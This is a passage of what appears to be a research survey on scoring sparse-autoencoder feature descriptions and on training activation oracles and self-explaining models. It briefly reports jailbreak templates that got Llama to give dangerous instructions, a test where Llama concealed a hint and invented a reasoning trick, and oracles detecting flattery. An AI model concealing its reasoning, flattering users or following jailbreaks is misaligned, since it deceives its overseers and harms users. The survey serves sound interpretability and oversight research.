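A simple rule can sometimes beat the scorer without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* looks at fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features. The pipeline usually cuts each active example so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked averaged 97.9% accuracy over active and inactive examples, while the language models that read the descriptions averaged 83.8%. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so the paper rebuilds them from the pipeline's code. If the paper instead places the marks in inactive examples at random, the rule's accuracy falls to 88.0% and its lead is no longer statistically clear.

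OpenAI's data has a similar weakness. Its files list each neuron's most activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts correlates at 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. The rule was chosen after seeing the data, but any system that can tell the most activating texts from the others could use the same trick.

None of this proves that language models used the shortcuts. They rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few fuzzing examples where it gave the wrong answer. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the real descriptions did help. The risk is greater when a scorer is trained on the stored examples. When a small scorer trained this way was tested on ordinary text, its score fell by 63%. On held-out stored examples,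 the same kind of scorer trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the first one's score. Using a simulator trained on such data as a reward may therefore reward something other than accurate descriptions.

Scores for individual features can also be unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. Rewording a description barely affected its simulator score, which suggests that the score responds to meaning. But in one small model, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulator scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Choi and colleagues found much better agreement between two sets of test texts, with scores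 differing by only 0.04 on average, perhaps because they picked strongly activating texts from a far larger collection.

### Near misses and effects on outputs

One reply to these criticisms is to test each description on near misses, usually called *hard negatives*. For the description "city names", these would be texts that mention countries or people but no cities. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds them automatically by searching for texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It uses up to 50 hard negatives per feature, alongside 50 random inactive texts, and has one model write the descriptions and a different one test them.

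The scoring formula can help as well. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the share $r^+$ of active texts that a description covers and the share $r^-$ of inactive texts that it rejects, and combines them as

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A description that covers everything and rejects nothing scores zero. If "proper nouns" covers every active text but rejects only half of the inactive ones, it scores about 0.67. It would score 1 if the inactive texts were random ones that contained no names, so the inactive set needs hard negatives, such as texts that contain names but don't activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds that most common metrics fail at least one of two basic tests about missing and extra labels. Mixing top-activating texts with random ones, as Bills and colleagues did, also fails.

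How much a description's breadth matters depends on what the description is used for. Neuronpedia lists three automatic descriptions of a single feature in Llama-3.1-8B: "scientific texts", jargon from molecular biology and medicine, and mentions of one protein complex. All three would probably score well when tested against random web pages. The vaguest might be good enough for someone searching for features about biology, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to suppress the feature without disturbing others. In pilot experiments with their own tool, Choi and colleagues could steer a model better when a neuron's description also predicted which related texts would leave the neuron inactive.

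Hard negatives still only test when a feature is active. To test its effect, Bills and colleagues also proposed an *ablation score*, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the target's output moves:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(M_{\text{simulated}}(x),\, M(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(M_{\text{mean}}(x),\, M(x))]}$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the target's predicted probabilities for the next token, averaged over the text, and $M_{\text{mean}}$ is the target with the neuron held at its average activation. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations preserve the output perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average activation. The team mostly used correlation because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable substitute. But the best-scoring descriptions helped little in the interventions on verbs, times and places, so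 correlation looks doubtful as a way to judge whether a description captures a neuron's function.

Even the ablation score starts from a description of what activates the neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such descriptions from descriptions of how a feature affects the text the model generates. The two can differ. For example, a feature may be active on phrases about bidding but make words about warfare more likely. Researchers could test the second kind of description by strengthening the feature and checking whether the predicted words become more likely. Rewarding an assistant only for predicting activations would not encourage it to mention warfare.

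## Training an assistant to predict behaviour from activations

A feature description summarises a feature's activity over thousands of texts, so it is of limited help in understanding what a model is doing on one particular input. An alternative is to train a second language model to answer questions about the target's activations on that input. Researchers had already tried inserting activations into a copy of the target, without further training, and asking it what they meant. But as Barez and colleagues point out, such activations are unlike anything in the copy's training. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) addressed this problem in *LatentQA* by fine-tuning the second model, and later assistants of this type build on their design.

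### Answers taken from the source text

Each training example in LatentQA consists of activations, a question and an answer. A commercial language model wrote instructions, for example to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about them. The target model read an instruction followed by a conversation, and the researchers saved its activations. They then inserted these into an early layer of a second model, the decoder, at the positions of placeholder tokens, and fine-tuned the decoder to give the recorded answer to a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples they kept only the activations from the conversation, so the decoder had to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations of later tokens.

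The decoder in *LatentQA* outperformed competing probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in activations, on tasks such as uncovering a hidden system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message). It improved with more data and larger models.

The paper describes its training data as "pseudo-labeled". The researchers took the answers from the instruction in the target's prompt and assumed that the target followed it. If the target ignored the instruction to talk like a pirate, the recorded answer would presumably still be that it talks like one.

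### Three kinds of training data

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted an assistant that could handle questions very unlike its training questions. They trained one for each of four models, including Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. An oracle is a copy of the target plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Only the adapter changes during training. The oracle's prompt names the layer that the activations came from, contains one placeholder token per activation, and ends with the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the residual stream $h_i$ at each placeholder:

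$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the target's activation. The formula uses only its direction and rescales it to the length of $h_i$, the vector already at the placeholder. Pan and colleagues had overwritten $h_i$ instead. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that when Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting, the vectors at the placeholders became about five orders of magnitude longer during training.

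The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Kind of data | The activations come from | Typical task | The answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions, reused from LatentQA | a conversation in which the target has instructions about how to behave | "What is the assistant's tone?" | a model that has read the instructions |
| Classification | a text from one of seven existing data sets | "Is this sentiment positive?" | the data set's label |
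| Context prediction | up to 20 consecutive tokens of web text or conversation | predict up to 20 tokens before or after them | the text itself |

An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions came close to the best earlier interpretability methods on three tests with models trained to keep a secret. But its success depended heavily on the training settings. On one of these tests, it scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second-best. Adding classification data improved its answers on seven classification datasets it hadn't trained on, which is unsurprising because their questions have the same form as the training questions. Context-prediction data needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much as they like.

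Karvonen and colleagues compared the mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test. Training on all three kinds of data gave the best result on ten, and came within error of the best on the other two. Adding a kind of data also adds examples, so the team separated the two effects on Qwen3-8B by fixing the total at 400,000 examples. Giving 60% of them to context prediction improved most scores, even though it left fewer ordinary questions and answers. Training on the full million examples did better still. But on a test about facts that fine-tuning had put into Claude Haiku 3.5, all the mixtures scored within error of each other.

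Every answer in the table is a fact about the text the target was reading or about its instructions, not an observation of what the target did. A perfect score on this training data would show that activations contain a great deal of information about the surrounding text. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* objects that an oracle could achieve that score by reconstructing the text and answering from it.

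### A bottleneck of sixteen concepts per token

An oracle's answer also doesn't show which part of the activation it is based on. Anthropic's summary of the work gives an example of why this matters. A target's activations may encode several details about a user without encoding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could infer that from those details, and researchers would wrongly attribute the inference to the target.

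The Predictive Concept Decoder, which Huang and colleagues published in the same month, makes answers easier to trace by sending all the information through a list of concepts. An encoder turns activations into concepts, and a decoder, again a copy of the target with an adapter, answers questions from them. For the activation $a^{(i)}$ at token $i$, the encoder computes

$$a'^{(i)} = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

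The target in all their experiments is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has 32,768 rows, each the direction for one concept. Multiplying this matrix by the activation and adding the learned offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives a strength for every concept. TopK keeps the 16 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ then adds up one learned vector for each of these 16 concepts, weighted by its strength, which gives a new vector with as many entries as the original activation. The researchers take the activation $a^{(i)}$ from layer 15 of the target and put the new vector $a'^{(i)}$ into layer 0 of the decoder.

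This limit applies to each token separately, so a passage of 16 tokens can send up to 256 active concepts to the decoder. A person checking an answer about a long conversation would still have a lot to read.

The encoder doesn't receive the question. If it did, it could in principle work out the answer and use one concept to signal "yes" and another to signal "no", and a person reading the list of concepts would learn nothing about how the answer was produced. Since the list has to work for any question, the encoder does best by including generally useful information. The decoder has to rely on the list because it doesn't receive the original activations.

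An SAE has a similar top-k step, but it learns features that reconstruct the activation. Huang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder learns the concepts that most help the decoder. Their decoder is a language model, which they call a very rough proxy for a person. They say that if the decoder were a person, this training would make the concepts readable by design.

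### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The training has two stages. For the first, pretraining, Huang and colleagues cut passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The target reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder converts the activations on the middle tokens into concepts, and the decoder has to predict the suffix, one token at a time, from these concepts and the suffix tokens so far. The loss is

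$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p_D\big(s^{(t)} \mid s^{(1:t-1)},\ \mathcal{E}(a^{(1:16)})\big)$$

where $s^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th suffix token, $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $p_D$ is the probability that the decoder assigns.

As a shortened example, suppose the prefix is about an orchestra and the middle ends with "the conductor", which could also mean someone who checks train tickets. By layer 15, attention has probably carried information from the prefix to the "conductor" token, so its activation reflects the musical sense. The decoder receives neither the prefix nor the word "conductor", so it can predict a suffix about a concert only if the encoder has passed on something about music.

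Many concepts drop out of use as training goes on, because a concept that never makes the top 16 has no effect on the loss and so never improves. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the dictionary died this way. Huang and colleagues therefore flag every concept that hasn't been in the top 16 for any of the last million tokens. For each activation $a$, they take the set $I$ of the 500 flagged concepts whose directions have the largest dot product with $a$, and add a second loss:

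$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500} \sum_{i \in I} W_{\text{enc},i} \cdot a, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}$$

Reducing this loss turns those directions slightly towards $a$, so the concepts that were closest to being active are more likely to activate next time. With this loss, more than 90% of the dictionary stayed in use in a run of the same length.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on multiple-choice questions about what the target assumes about its user, using the noisy, inferred labels described earlier. The training questions cover 78 attributes, such as employment. Half of the training sequences are still web text, so that the decoder doesn't forget what it learned in pretraining.

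### What pretraining rewards

The pretraining loss compares the decoder's prediction with the words that came next on the web page, not with what the target would have said. If a page continues with "Canberra" where the target would have predicted "Sydney", the loss rewards a decoder that answers "Canberra", even though "Sydney" is the correct answer to a question about the target's behaviour.

In pretraining, the correct answers come from web pages, not from the target model. Replacing the target with a different model would change the activations that the encoder reads but none of the correct answers, and nothing that the target's layers do after layer 15 affects the score. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that its training signal comes from predictions that "can be verified against actual model behavior". The statement is true of the tests and roughly true of the fine-tuning,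 whose labels come from the target's own answers.

In practice the gap may be small. Language models learn to predict text much like this, so the real continuation is on average a noisy sample of what the target predicts. The decoder also starts as a copy of the target, so it behaves like the target before any training. But overseers care most about cases where the target's prediction differs from the real continuation, such as when the target makes a mistake or hides something, and ordinary web text teaches the decoder little about them.

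Huang and colleagues also tried the more obvious loss, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the decoder's next-token probabilities are from the target's. They expected this to work better because it uses the target's probabilities for every possible token, whereas the web page provides only one token. The results were slightly worse.

The comparison used only 18 million tokens, and it found that the interpretability of the concepts stopped improving sooner. The paper doesn't report which objective produced a decoder that better predicts the target. So the experiment gives a reason to prefer web text for learning a readable dictionary, but it doesn't show that web text is as good as the target's own output for learning about the target. For the argument from competence, success in pretraining is evidence that the concepts carry information about the text from the target's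 middle layers. Only the later tests can provide evidence that the decoder gives information about the target's behaviour.

### Four tests on Llama

In most of the tests, Huang and colleagues compared their system with a decoder that reads the whole activation, without an encoder. They call this baseline LatentQA, although they trained it on the same pretraining and fine-tuning data as their own decoder. They also tried their decoder with the bottleneck removed at test time, which gives it the same architecture as the baseline.

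One test used two user attributes, gender and age, that were left out of the fine-tuning. In one example, a system message says that the user is a woman, and the user asks about brain fog. The decoder receives only the activations on the user's message and has to choose the gender that the target assumes. With little pretraining, the bottleneck made the decoder much less accurate. With 36 million or more tokens of pretraining, the decoder did about as well as the baseline, even though the bottleneck passes on only 16 concepts per token.

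The concepts in these examples aren't always easy to interpret. When the system message implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts included one for the name "Luis" and another for "Jeff" in names of people and places. A person might guess from these, without being sure, that the target represented the user as male.

Another test used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. The researchers combined 50 actions that Llama normally refuses to help with with three known attack templates: a word game, a request hidden among harmless ones, and a story about a dream. They sampled replies until a judge model confirmed that the attack had worked, and dropped the few combinations that failed ten times. They then gave the decoder the activations from the prompt, without the reply, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. An answer counted as "awareness" only if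 it named the whole harmful action. For comparison, they asked Llama similar questions, both within the conversation and as an outside reader of the transcript.

On the dream template, the decoder with 16 concepts named the action 50% of the time, while the other methods named it less than 30% of the time. On the word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score, even though the decoder had never trained without it. Passing 32 concepts tended to raise the score, but passing 64 could lower it. Huang and colleagues tried three phrasings of the question and reported the best one for each method and template, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. Two of the templates also contain the harmful action in full, so a decoder may only need to recover the prompt's topic to name the action in those cases.

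The researchers ran the secret-hint test described earlier on 50 prime numbers, asking the decoder ten times per prime whether the assistant was using a shortcut. The decoder without the bottleneck revealed the hint most often, followed closely by the baseline and then by the versions with the bottleneck. The 16-concept version began to succeed only after 72 million tokens of pretraining. Llama did much worse when asked directly, and tended to invent a clever trick. This comparison is a little unfair to Llama, because the prompt had told it to keep the hint secret and pretend to have found the answer itself.

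The last test used 58 concepts, such as trumpets and betrayal, from an earlier experiment on whether models can detect a concept planted in their own activations. For each concept, the team wrote a short passage about it and a similar one about something else, and subtracted the activations of the second from those of the first. They then shifted the target's activations on the message "Hi." in the resulting direction and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The decoder named the planted concept much more often than the baseline or Llama did, although it had never trained on activations altered in this way. With enough pretraining, the 16-concept version matched the one without a bottleneck.

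This test is the most convincing of the four because the text "Hi." contains no clue to the answer, so the decoder could find it only in the activations. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. But a planted direction may be much stronger and cleaner than anything that arises when the target reads text normally.

On the attack prompts, the decoder with its bottleneck removed did substantially better than the baseline, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same data. This is surprising, because one would expect a restriction on information only to reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer-grained concepts, and that it continues to do so after the bottleneck is removed.

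### Where more data stopped helping

The paper presents the system as improving with data, which is mostly right up to 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues measured concept quality by computing the average simulator score for 400 of the concepts, using the trained simulator described earlier, and by checking how well the best single concept could identify each user attribute. Both measures level off between 72 and 144 million tokens.

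With fewer than 36 million tokens, the new concepts had higher simulator scores than SAE features trained on the same text. With more data, SAEs that keep 50 features active scored higher, and raising the number of active concepts in the new system didn't close the gap in preliminary experiments. To find the cause, the researchers trained hybrid SAEs whose loss depends on how much their reconstructions change the target's output. The hybrids also levelled off, so the prediction objective is probably the cause. Huang and colleagues think it may be too easy. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, whereas a system trained on predictions gains little from encoding information that barely affects the next few words.

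The later tests used the 72-million-token version because its concepts were the most interpretable before the plateau. The improvements on attacks and hints therefore occur between 9 and 72 million tokens, and the paper does not show whether they continue beyond that. Steinhardt's proposal depends on turning much more computing power into understanding, so this plateau comes rather early.

An ordinary SAE also did better at showing people what was in an activation. For each planted concept, the researchers listed the 16 dictionary entries closest to the planted direction, and a judge model rated their descriptions. Both the SAE and the new system reliably had at least one related entry, but more of the SAE's entries were directly relevant. One of the new system's entries for "dog" was a plural marker that appears before words like "Worms". The researchers concede that "standard SAEs may still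 be the best concept dictionary" for studying the target's activations.

Yet when the researchers froze an SAE as the encoder and trained only the decoder, the decoder did poorly on the user attributes. So the dictionary that was better for human readers was worse for the decoder. The bottleneck was supposed to serve both, but the training never rewards the encoder for making sense to a person. Researchers can still use the bottleneck to look up which concepts were active when the decoder makes an odd claim, such as that Llama refuses requests out of concern about liability.

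### Recipes from 2026

Later work has mostly changed the training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make oracles less vague and less prone to false claims. They blamed part of the problem on the LatentQA questions. Many ask for details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain those details, so the oracle learns to guess. The questions are also about text that someone else wrote, so they don't target the model's own reasoning.

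Their replacement starts from reasoning the target wrote while solving a problem. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. Because the answer depends on what the target did next, this training is much closer to predicting behaviour.

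Bauer and colleagues scored the results on a new set of eleven tests, adjusted so that zero means chance. The original recipe scored 0.244, and replacing only the LatentQA questions raised this to 0.310, the largest gain from any single step. In a separate run, they kept the old questions and replaced the web text in the context-prediction task with text that the target had generated. They had expected this to help because one can predict a web page without knowing much about the model's internal state, but the score rose only to 0.274. The score reached 0.435 with both changes, activations from five neighbouring layers, and a doubled weight for the injected activations.

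The target's own output thus seems to be better training material than web text, but the evidence is modest. The larger gain came with better questions from a newer model, so the source of the text may not explain all of it. According to the paper, capabilities improved only marginally, but the oracles became much more pleasant to use. A combined score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

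The paper warns that although loss on context prediction falls very predictably as training continues, performance on the tests doesn't always improve, and the oracle may just be fitting surface statistics of the text. Most of the improvement came in the first 10% of training. Oracles trained on narrow tasks about a model's reasoning could match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

Test scores can also understate what an oracle can detect. On one test, the original oracle's yes/no answers about whether the target was flattering its user were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it was strongly biased towards answering "no". Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" still ranked the cases fairly well. A randomly chosen case of flattery ranked above a randomly chosen case without flattery about 83% of the time.

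Other researchers now mix the two sources of text. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the training mix for Qwen3.6-27B is 37.5% questions about users, 37.5% web text, 20% prediction of responses written without visible reasoning, and 5% prediction of the next step in a chain of reasoning. The method also copies activations from every layer of the target into the corresponding layer of the oracle.

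In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, by contrast, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues freeze the language model and train only an adapter that rescales the input vector and adds a fixed offset. For a model of Llama-3.1-8B's width, the adapter has 4,097 parameters. They report that this is enough to produce reliable descriptions of SAE features, which suggests that the model already has much of the ability to describe activations, and that training mainly has to put those activations in a form the model can use.

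More training can also remove abilities. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles' blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. If the oracle answers "no" when asked about such a concept, a researcher can't tell whether the concept is missing from the activation or the oracle is failing to report it.

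All of these systems learn from recorded answers. Bauer and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that were specific, insightful and not obviously wrong. One rubric item, which is close to an automatic check, was whether the answer changed when the oracle received activations from a very different context. Most of the other items needed a language model to judge them. The oracle improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the team wasn't confident that it had become more useful to researchers. They still think reinforcement learning is promising, but they couldn't get a judge model to tell good answers from bad ones reliably, even with an explicit rubric.

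## Training a model to report on its own computation

Most assistants that read activations began as copies of the models they study. This choice makes sense if a model can explain itself better than other models can. If so, researchers might also do better to train models to report on themselves than to build outside observers. Researchers disagree about whether models have this advantage.

### Privileged access

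Philosophers of mind use the term *privileged access* for the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel yourself but other people have to infer from what you say and do. Barez and colleagues describe an equivalent for language models, in which a model given suitable prompting or training may be able to use internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. This would make it a better interpreter of itself.

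An accurate self-report doesn't show that a model has special access to its own computation, because an outsider might have been just as accurate. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) presents cases in which Google's Gemini correctly judged whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was high or low. It counts these cases as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) rejects this definition. In its tests, models tended to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, so they were probably relying on the style of the sentence.

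The usual test compares two models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trains one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model predicts its own behaviour in new cases better than the second model does, it presumably has some source of information besides the training data.

### Predicting their own answers

Binder and colleagues asked each model about answers it would have given to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the word it would have used to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the question and continue the text. They didn't let the models reason in writing first. They trained each model on 30,000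 examples and tested it on the same kinds of property with different data sets.

Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted them 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted them 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the results. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples, when it was about 35%. GPT-3.5, however, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

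Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answer more often.

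"Looking Inward" suggests that the models use *self-simulation*, in which the earlier layers work out the answer the model would give and the later layers extract the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common response when asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

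If this is right, the advantage is real but explains little about the model's computation. A model can simulate its answer without representing how it reaches that answer, much as a calculator could display only the last digit of a product without showing how it multiplies. Binder and colleagues accept that their tasks have no practical use, since anyone who wants the answer can run the model.

The advantage also disappeared in predicting whether a model will change its answer under pressure from a user, which overseers might care about. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

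### Reporting how they weigh a decision

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tried to get closer to the reasons for a model's choices. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the options. The decision-maker always chooses the option $o$ with the larger total

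$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's normalised value on it. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −60, then high ceilings count against a condo.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate which weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, gave reports that correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

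Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. GPT-4o's correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and the smaller model's rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

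That last result is the most promising, because it suggests that training models to report instilled preferences helps them report preferences that nobody instilled. But common sense is a serious alternative explanation for it. The models had to guess what Valjean would want in a cereal, and another model trained on the same reports might describe those guesses just as well. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. They point out that even for the random weights, training a model to choose in a certain way may also have taught it to describe itself that way.

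Their paper calls the weights "internal processes", which seems too strong because the researchers estimated them from the model's choices. A network can choose as if it were adding up five weighted attributes without containing five such weights.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that when a model predicts its own behavior better than a very different model does, the reason may just be that the two models differ. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

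They measured each model's preferences in two ways. Given a grammatical sentence $S_1$ and an ungrammatical variant $S_2$, the direct preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

which depends only on how likely the model is to produce each sentence. For the second measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A can introspect, its replies should track its own direct preferences more closely than they track those of a near twin.

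The correlations between models' replies and direct preferences were low, never above 0.25 even within a single model. They were somewhat higher for similar pairs of models than for dissimilar ones, but a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than those of nearly identical models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer for all models to agree on. The models did well on most of the underlying language tasks, so they must have understood the questions.

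The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues did no training, and Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves poorly before training. The remaining dispute is about how to interpret the advantage in self-prediction that appears after training. GPT-4o is a weak comparison for Llama 70B because the two models are very different. A fairer comparison would be a second Llama, trained from a different random start and then taught the same facts about the first. If models predict themselves by simulating their own answers, the second Llama would probably do well too, because it would usually simulate the same answer as the first. Song and colleagues allow that larger, closed models might still show introspection without training.

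### Three tasks with one training loss

Li and colleagues extended the comparison from a model's outputs to its internals. In each of their tasks, a procedure $T$ produces the correct answer to a question $q$ about the target $M$, and the assistant learns to write that answer by supervised fine-tuning, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{A}\big(T(M,q) \mid q\big)\big]$$

where $p_A$ is the probability that the assistant gives to a text. The tasks differ in $T$ and in what the assistant receives.

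The researchers insert a feature's direction in place of a word in a prompt like "What does [vector] mean at layer 12?", and the assistant has to produce the feature's description from Neuronpedia. The training uses only SAE features. The tests add two harder kinds of vector: full activations from ordinary web text, and differences between the activations on two related sentences. These have no reference descriptions, so the researchers rely on the simulator score.

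The assistant predicts a patching result, as in the Paris question, from the target's text, the pasted vector, and the layers and token where it is pasted. The prompts also list possible answers, such as France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt and "unknown".

The assistant predicts how removing a hint affects the target model's answer, given only the text of a multiple-choice question followed by the hint. The researchers get the label by running the target with and without the hint. For Qwen3-8B the hint was "The answer is B", while for Llama it was presented as the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". They chose the wording for each target to get enough cases where removing the hint changes the answer and enough where it doesn't.

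In all three tasks, the target stays frozen and only its copy is trained. Li and colleagues concede that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because training changes the copy, but they think explaining an existing model is more useful than insisting on strict consistency. Freezing the target also keeps the labels correct throughout training and prevents the score from rising because the target has become easier to describe.

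The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as the target. An exact match requires correctly stating whether the answer changes and giving the right answer.

| Assistant | Patching, exact match | Patching, changed or not (macro F1) | Hint removal, exact match | Hint removal, changed or not (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
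| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |

Training clearly matters most, and after it Qwen predicts itself better than Llama predicts it. Llama also predicts itself better than Qwen predicts it, but by a smaller margin, 48.6 to 41.7 on patching and 63.8 to 56.7 on hints. Qwen's advantage on its own data therefore isn't just due to greater ability.

The hint results conflict with other work. Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on pressure from users. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effects of realistic prompt edits and also found none. The question format may explain the conflict. When a target usually follows its hints, whether removing "The answer is B" changes the answer depends mostly on whether the target would have chosen B anyway. A copy of the target can work that out by simulating one letter, which is easier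 than simulating a long reply to an edited prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the failures on film reviews and stories.

### Most of the score from 0.8% of the features

Li and colleagues also argue that self-explanation needs little data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features using only 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total. On held-out features, it reached 71% of its final score from a judge model and 80% of its final simulator score. On full activations, it reached 89% of its final score. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same small set to describe Llama's features, reached 35%, 24% and 46% of its own final scores, respectively, which were lower than Llama's.

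This matters in practice because descriptions are expensive to produce. But the percentages are measured from zero, and even an untrained Llama scores well above that. Li and colleagues inserted vectors into one, asked it to define the "word" it had received, and kept the best of five attempts with the vector scaled by different amounts. This baseline scored 36.4 on the simulator measure for held-out features and 43.3 on full activations. Going by the published percentages, the copy trained on 0.8% of the features scored about 36 and 44, close to the baseline.

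On those two measures, the small training set brought the copy roughly to the level an untrained Llama could already reach with a lucky choice of scaling. On the judge's measure, training raised the score from 40.1 to about 54. The result probably means that a model can describe its own vectors fairly well before training, and that a thousand examples per layer make it do so reliably in the expected style. Qwen, by contrast, has to learn to read Llama's vectors from scratch.

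### Self-knowledge or shared coordinates

Qwen has difficulty interpreting Llama's vectors because the meaning of a direction in activation space is a convention specific to each network. Two separately trained networks may both represent cities, but there is no reason for them to use the same direction. A copy of the target model shares the target's conventions, so it could describe the target's vectors well without any special knowledge of itself.

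Li and colleagues report results that can be used to test this. When they used Qwen or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the assistant, they passed each vector through a learned linear map into the assistant's space. For the 70B model, they compared starting this map from random numbers with first training it to convert the target's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same text. In the table below, the target is Llama-3.1-8B, and similarity is the average dot-product similarity between the two models' activations, as a percentage.

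| Assistant | Similarity to the target | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the copy) | identical before training | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6 | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
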